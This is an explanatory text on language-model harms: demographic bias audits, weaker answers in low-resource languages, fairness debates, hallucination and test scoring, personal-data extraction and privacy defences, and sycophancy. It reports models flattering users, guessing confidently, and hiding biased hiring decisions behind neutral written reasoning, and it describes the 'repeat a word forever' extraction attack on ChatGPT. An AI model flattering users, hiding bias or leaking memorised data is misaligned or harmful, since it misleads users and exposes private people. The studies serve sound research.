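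Doctors have long given Black patients less treatment for pain. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on 56 pain treatment cases, varying the patient's race and sex through either a label or a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. The pain ratings were practically equal. The results for opioids were less precise, and in a first study of four models the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

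The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital could therefore give every group equally poor care.

These audits state the patient's identity or imply it with a name, but chatbot users also reveal theirs by how they write. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used about 8,000 real conversations between chatbots and people whose age, sex and ethnicity were known. They added the same question to the end of each conversation and compared the answers of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3.

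Llama 3 answered nearly half of the medical questions differently for Black and White users. These differences did not always disadvantage Black users, since both Llama 3 and Qwen3 were more likely to advise them to see a doctor. Older users were less likely to get that advice for the same symptoms. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for a government benefit, although eligibility did not depend on sex. Results on the legal questions were mixed. Qwen3 more often told Black users that the law favored them, and Llama 3 did the same for women.

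Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so ordinary questions would probably show smaller effects. Some people had stated their identity in the conversation, and the study did not separate these cases from those where the model could infer identity only from writing style. The salary differences were small, at most a little over $400.

### Worse answers in some languages

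Gaps between languages can be much larger than gaps between names. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, after medical experts corrected every translation. Average accuracy on questions with fixed answers was lower than in English by about 2 to 4 percentage points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, 15 in Swahili and 29 in Zulu.

The best commercial models, five in this study, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in languages with less digital text than in those with plenty, while one open model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 27 points lower. Models with extra medical training also scored 14 to 21 points lower.

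Patients in places with poor internet access may have to rely on a small model that runs offline. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested five such models and one leading commercial model in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. They asked 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one question, a patient who felt well after two months of tuberculosis treatment asked whether to stop, which would be dangerous. Two Hausa speakers used Nigeria's national guidelines to score each answer from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful).

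The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the commercial model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. One of the small models often replied in Swahili, which is not closely related to Hausa. The study covered only 128 answers, and the two scorers often disagreed about whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency was harmful or just useless. But both scorers found a large gap between the small models and the commercial one, so the Hausa language is not the obstacle. Getting better answers in Hausa requires paying for a better model or training a small one on more Hausa.

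### What the remedies achieve

Developers can balance the training data by collecting more text from missing groups, or by adding copies of sentences with the group swapped, so that "he" and "she" appear equally often with "doctor". Swapping works for stereotypes, but it can't supply missing text, such as medical texts in Hausa. Models perform better in languages with more text, which suggests that collecting more would help, though those languages also differ in other ways. Relaxing the filters that remove African-American English would take less work, but might let in more abusive text.

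Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a model on matched pairs of tweets, training it to give a tweet in dialect the same ratings as its standard version. This reduced the gap in ratings for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated one tweet at a time. The improvement was inconsistent when the model compared two tweets side by side, where the gap had been largest.

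Deployers usually can't retrain a model, so they often instruct it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works in simple tests but fails in realistic ones. They gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet an instruction against bias, then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning, which gave neutral grounds for each decision.

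Removing names from CVs may not prevent language models from treating candidates differently by race, because CVs contain other clues. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mainly White one, such as Georgetown. The models' decisions still differed by race. Differences in the colleges' prestige or location may also matter, but removing the models' internal representation of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

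That internal method worked best in their trials. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read texts about Black and White people, and found the direction in which the two averages differed. As the model reads a new CV, the method moves its activity along that direction to the midpoint:

new v = v + (b − v·u) u

Here v is the activity, a long list of numbers, and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. The product v·u measures how far the activity lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two group averages. If the average is 2 for White candidates and 4 for Black candidates, b is 3. The method sets every candidate's value to 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

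This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by up to 3.7 points for others. However, a deployer needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service rarely give.

Leaving the final decision to a person does not reliably prevent a model's bias from affecting the outcome. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that preferred one race. Even when its bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

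### Disagreement about what fairness requires

Developers cannot determine from measurements alone which differences they should remove. Gao and colleagues take fairness to mean equal treatment, so that two people with the same qualifications should get the same answer. They consider a preference for Black candidates as much of a fault as a preference for White ones. Equal treatment is the easiest standard to test, because a paired audit measures it directly. But sometimes identity should change the answer. A chatbot should recommend cervical screening to most women and not to most men, so an auditor must first decide which differences are justified. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor check that the correct answers to their medical questions did not depend on who was asking.

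Others want more equal outcomes. In the engineering example, they would ask why only 20 of the women were qualified. If schools had discouraged girls from engineering, a system that treats applicants equally would pass on that disadvantage. Opponents argue that if the employer took 35 people from each group, 15 qualified men would lose out though they did nothing to cause the disadvantage, and that schools are a better place to correct it than a hiring system. Both sides can accept every number in the example and still disagree about who should bear the burden of past unfairness.

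A third idea, political neutrality, has become government policy in the United States. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles (Federal Register, 2025). "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

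The order applies only to models the government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everybody than to maintain two versions.

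Supporters of the order can cite evidence from several audits, which found that recent models favour Black or female candidates. If developers caused this by training against bias, they overcorrected. Critics doubt that the order would produce neutrality. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the government is redefining neutrality "through a political lens", and notes that a related plan calls for the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and DEI from its guidance on AI risks.

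According to AGORA's summary, the order bars developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan or ideological judgments. Read strictly, this neutrality rule could discourage developers from deliberately training a model to stop penalising African-American English, while leaving alone any prejudice the model picked up unintentionally from web text. However, a model that misjudges people because of their dialect is hardly accurate or objective.

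Neutrality is also hard to test. An auditor can swap a name in a prompt and expect the same answer, but people disagree about what a neutral answer on affirmative action would be. They might more easily agree that a chatbot should not change facts to suit its audience. Kearney and colleagues found that both models they tested changed their answers in this way on politically charged questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more common. The models gave liberal-leaning answers more often to women than to men, and conservative-leaning answers more often to older users.

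## False answers and exposed personal data

A chatbot can harm people without being abusive or prejudiced. It may give a false answer that the user acts on, or reveal a fact about a private person. Both harms are usually unintended, and both arise from how a model learns facts from text.

### Why likely text can be false

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

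Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling mostly follows patterns, and it can learn Einstein's birthday because the date appears on many pages. But an unfamiliar name gives no clue to the person's birthday. The model has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it writes one, and 364 of the 365 dates it could write are wrong.

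Kalai and colleagues turned this into a proof. Imagine an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Anyone can use a language model to sort them, by accepting each statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The share of false statements the model writes then depends on how badly it sorts:

writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of false ones, so it is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model that missorts 10% of statements will therefore write something false at least about 20% of the time. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so almost every date the model writes will be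 wrong.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the proof also gives a rough minimum error rate that depends only on the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that a text that mentions many birthdays only once probably leaves out many more, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

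The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real models go wrong for other reasons too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also reproduce common misconceptions, so not every wrong answer is a guess. Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

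Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. The proof applies to models immediately after pretraining, and developers can change the models' behaviour afterwards.

### How scoring rewards guesses

Developers try to reduce false answers after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. For example, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know".

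They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers. If p is the probability that an answer is right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
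|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |

Suppose two models have both learned the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while the other guesses and gets six of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the guessing model scores 76 and the other scores 70. Deducting three points for each wrong answer lowers the guessing model's score to 4, because it got 24 questions wrong, and leaves the other model's score at 70.

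Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want the makers of these tests to penalize wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold t in the instructions. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do less, because developers would still compete on the tests that reward guessing. *Nature* published the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

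The arithmetic proves that guessing raises the expected score on these tests, but not how much of the hallucination in current chatbots results from this incentive. OpenAI's plain summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They affect hallucination when a developer picks the highest-scoring version of a model or uses the same right-or-wrong marks as rewards in training.

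Preference training can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rank answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time, but it was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Preference training has also reduced some false output, such as conspiracy theories.

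Rewarding models for admitting when they don't know an answer seems to work, at least in experiments. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models received part of the reward for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing right ones, particularly in larger models.

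### How often current models hallucinate

The company Artificial Analysis already penalizes wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly, so it answered about 12% wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered.

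Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Fable's rate is about 57% (12 out of 21), while that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4%, so Gemini gave a wrong answer to at most 4% of all the questions. A model can get a low rate just by often declining to answer, and the far smaller LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. Fable may be the better choice for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but someone who cannot check the answers may be better off with Gemini.

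OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI briefly changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day before restoring them. Two Stanford researchers complained to her that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of questions. Astra probably hallucinates less than Sol, since its rate is lower in both sets of figures, but the 4.2% cannot be compared with anyone else's figures.

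Progress has been slower on some tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often models invent the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download. An attacker can publish malware under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the rate of invented names ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The best model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%.

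Many chatbots can now search the web before answering, which should help with facts the model never learned. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* with deliberately difficult questions, each with two follow-ups. They told the models to cite a source for each factual claim, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For coding, the figures are the share of responses that used a nonexistent package or function.

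| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The rates are high partly because a true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. Search lowered both averages substantially, but it did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus with coding.

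Search mainly prevents invented sources. On the questions about research papers, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7% with search. But 30% of its claims were still not supported by the cited paper, and for GPT-5.2 the figure was 52%. One reason is that many of the papers the models found were PDFs they could not open. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared later in the conversation.

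Fan and colleagues also asked the models short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some made up. The models often admitted ignorance about the made-up ones but tended to guess about the real ones. A little information in the training text may be riskier than none, because a guess then has some chance of being right.

### Invented cases and bad medical advice

Courts have the best records of damage from hallucination, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a party cites. In 2023 a judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected 2,334 such decisions from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check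 AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). With few exceptions, his collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

Charlotin's count of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues punished. Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

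Some errors may only have become harder to notice. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that cite real cases for points those cases do not make, rely on decisions that a higher court has set aside, or give up an argument the client needed. These resemble the unsupported claims that Fan and colleagues found even with search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools that look up cases before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers.

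Bad medical advice is harder to count than errors in court filings, which judges can record in published decisions. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 case report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a man of 60 who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been misleading rather than false.

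### Why people do not check

Most harm from hallucination happens only when a user fails to check the answer, so one could argue that the user is responsible. The argument is strong for lawyers, who have a professional duty to check and can find out within minutes whether a case exists. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports that one American legal team had to correct a brief because it cited fake cases, and that the corrected brief contained more of them.

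A language model can write a false sentence as fluently and confidently as a true one, so the style of an answer gives no sign that it needs checking. Experience can also mislead users. If 4% of a chatbot's answers are false, about two thirds of the people who check their first ten answers will find no errors, and they may reasonably stop checking. Some people see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. A British crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case that apparently came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

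Thorough checking also takes longer than most people can spare. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten of the models' answers, which took around ten hours, or five minutes per claim. And catching some errors requires the expertise that the user came to the chatbot to get. Hicks explains that a free search tool can reveal a fake citation, but only a careful reading reveals that a real case does not support the point, and only a lawyer who knows the client will notice a weak argument. People who cannot afford a lawyer therefore have no one to check for weak arguments.

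People still have to check a chatbot's answers after being warned that it makes mistakes. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, and 35 of them used language models. Many distrusted the output and had routines for checking it, but kept using the models because they feared falling behind colleagues who used them. Researchers are better at checking sources than most people, so the public probably checks less. Developers can reduce this work for both groups by training models to say when they don't know something.

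### Personal data in the training text

A model can also memorise personal data from its training text. If a web page gives someone's ten-digit phone number, a model that has not memorised it can do no better than give each digit a probability of about 10%, for a total loss of about 23. If the model memorises the number, the loss falls almost to zero. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to memorise text that it cannot predict in any other way, such as names, addresses and phone numbers.

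Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that language models can reveal personal data from their training text. They had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages and checked 1,800 to which the model gave suspiciously high probabilities. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data, including 46 with the names of private individuals and 32 with contact details. In one case, GPT-2 reproduced a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and street address, all from a single document. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorised more.

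ChatGPT's additional training did not remove this problem. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually stopped and sometimes began to write out training text. They obtained more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

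Newer measurements are more reassuring, though they come from a developer testing its own models. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google gave the models the beginnings of training documents and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. They did this much less often than Google's earlier models, and an automatic scan found no personal information in the memorised text. But Google did not try to trick the models as Nasr and colleagues had tricked ChatGPT, and a scan for phone numbers and similar patterns can miss a sentence about someone's illness.

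These tests all measure what someone can extract by trying. An ordinary user is much less likely to come across a stranger's phone number, but personal data can still leak without an attacker, as it did from the chatbot Lee Luda.

### Personal facts that a model works out

A model can also reveal a private fact it has never read, by inferring it from what someone writes. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, age and income. In one of their examples, a comment mentions waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, so a model can conclude that the writer lives there. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

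People could often work out the same facts, but the researchers estimated that a model did it at about a hundredth of the cost. A stalker or an advertiser could therefore profile thousands of people. Models can also infer personal details during ordinary conversations. Llama 3 and Qwen3 seem to have done this when their medical and legal answers varied with the user's identity.

Removing personal data from the training text does little to stop a model from inferring personal details, because the clues are in what people write later. The model interprets those clues using harmless and useful knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns.

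### Deduplication, noise and refusal

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated text from the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* that models reproduced a passage appearing ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained without duplicates copied text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

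Deduplication therefore has almost no drawbacks, and developers such as the Allen Institute for AI do it routinely. But it cannot fully protect someone whose details appear in only one document, such as the person whose address GPT-2 reproduced.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee for single records. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

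P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The formula limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of getting any particular model. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 2, no outcome is more than about 7.4 times as likely with the record as without it, apart from a tiny allowance δ (unrelated to the δ in the proof about hallucination). The training algorithm enforces this limit by restricting how far any one record can move the weights and adding random noise to each adjustment.

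The noise makes the model worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with this noise from the start, with ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged that private training produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee also applied to each 1,024-token passage rather than to each person, so it was weaker for someone whose phone number appeared in many passages.

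Differential privacy reduces accuracy unevenly because its noise hides whatever is rare. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that accuracy fell most for groups with little training data. The noise would also hide rare but useful facts, such as the symptoms of an uncommon disease. A model that had not learned these facts would give either no answer or a made-up one, so stronger privacy could mean more hallucination.

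Refusal training teaches the model not to repeat memorised text, but the text stays in the model. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of an assistant declining to give out a private person's address. This takes little effort and blocks casual requests, and it can also stop a chatbot from repeating details it finds by searching the web. But ChatGPT had already been through safety training when Nasr and colleagues got it to write out phone numbers, using a strange request unlike any it had been trained to refuse. A model that refuses too readily will also withhold details meant to be public, such as the phone number of a politician's office.

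In practice, developers mostly combine the less demanding methods. They remove duplicates and some personal details before pretraining, then train the model to refuse requests for personal data and add filters to the product. Google released its differentially private model, VaultGemma, as a small, separate model, which suggests that the drawbacks of differential privacy were still too great for its main products. The less demanding methods make leaks rare but don't guarantee that any particular person's data will stay private.

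## Why models agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. It includes what Dinan and colleagues called the yea-sayer effect. A sycophantic chatbot can replace a correct answer with a false one because the user objected, or it may praise a bad plan because the user is plainly attached to it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

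On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The new version flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

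OpenAI traced the problem to how it scores answers during reinforcement learning. It combines several weighted reward signals, which reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

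As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, even though both signals' scores are the same as before.

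OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The model generally did well on the standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although some of the company's researchers were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to finding the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had rewarded.

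Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even if users liked the model. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

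OpenAI published this early assessment of its own mistake four days after the rollback began. It did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal rather than the other changes.

### How a small preference grows

Preference training tries to raise the reward of a model's answers without moving the model too far from where it started. If training achieves the best possible balance, each answer's new probability is

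new P(answer) = P(answer) × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here P is the probability before training, and β is the optimisation strength, which is higher when the developer lets training move the model further from its original probabilities to increase reward. Z is the sum of P × e^(β × reward) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The rewards come from raters' comparisons of answers. In the usual method, if raters choose one answer over another with probability p, the reward model learns to give the first a reward ln(p / (1 − p)) higher than the second. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model can either agree or correct the mistake. If raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, its reward is about 0.5 higher. If they choose the correction 62% of the time, its reward is higher by the same amount. The table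 starts with a model that agrees 20% of the time.

| Optimisation strength β | Agrees, if raters slightly favour agreement | Agrees, if raters slightly favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% |
| 8 | 93% | 0.5% |

As in the example of the nurses, a mild preference can become a near certainty. The same process can almost eliminate sycophancy if the raters slightly prefer the truth.

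In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) extend this reasoning to any number of answers. They prove that training makes a model agree more with a false belief exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how undecided the model was before training. A model that almost always corrected the user has few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

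Weak optimisation favours whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation can favour the other kind, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards. For example, if every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 3, the agreeing answers average only 0.3. At β = 0.5 training makes agreement rarer, but at β = 2 it makes agreement more common, because the model learns to give the charming answer. A similar result holds if the developer, instead of training the model, has it write several answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

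Shapira and colleagues also trace the rewards back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between them. If the reward model can represent the raters' choices exactly, agreement gets the higher average reward whenever the raters' log-odds of choosing it, ln(p / (1 − p)), are positive on average, where p is the probability that they choose the agreeing answer. A few comparisons in which nearly everyone rejects the agreeing answer can therefore outweigh many in which a slight majority prefers it. If the reward model fits the choices imperfectly, agreement still gets the higher average reward as long as the raters' bias toward it is large enough compared with the error.

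These proofs assume unlimited data and perfect training, so the researchers also tested real reward models. For each question, they gave the user a mistaken belief, then had a model write 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The corrections got the higher average reward on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40% of them. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and less so on the others, as the theory predicted.

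Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the people who asked the questions.

### Whether preference training is to blame

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this with three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine, whether it shares the opinions of a user who has described their views, and whether it flatters people who ask for personal advice. Higher scores mean more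 sycophancy, and on the opinion test 50% is neutral.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on examples | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Correct answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
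| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On personal advice, almost all of the increase had happened by the end of fine-tuning. OLMo 3's biggest late rise was on opinions. It came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which followed preference training.

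Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. Preference training still pushed the models toward sycophancy, since the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones.

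A second study, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect at the preference stage in OLMo 3, one of the same models. When the researchers objected to the model's correct answers to factual questions, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

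The two studies pressured the model in different ways. Blank and colleagues used short objections that named no other answer, such as "Are you sure?", on multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to citing sources. The fine-tuned OLMo 3 already scored about 60% against these rebuttals, so this test may have missed its growing readiness to yield to mild objections. However, both studies found that preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to abandon a correct answer.

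Blank and colleagues trace OLMo 3's increase to the models that wrote its preference data. For about half of the pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model writes better answers, but it was 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test. When the researchers trained only on these pairs, OLMo 3's sycophancy rate rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

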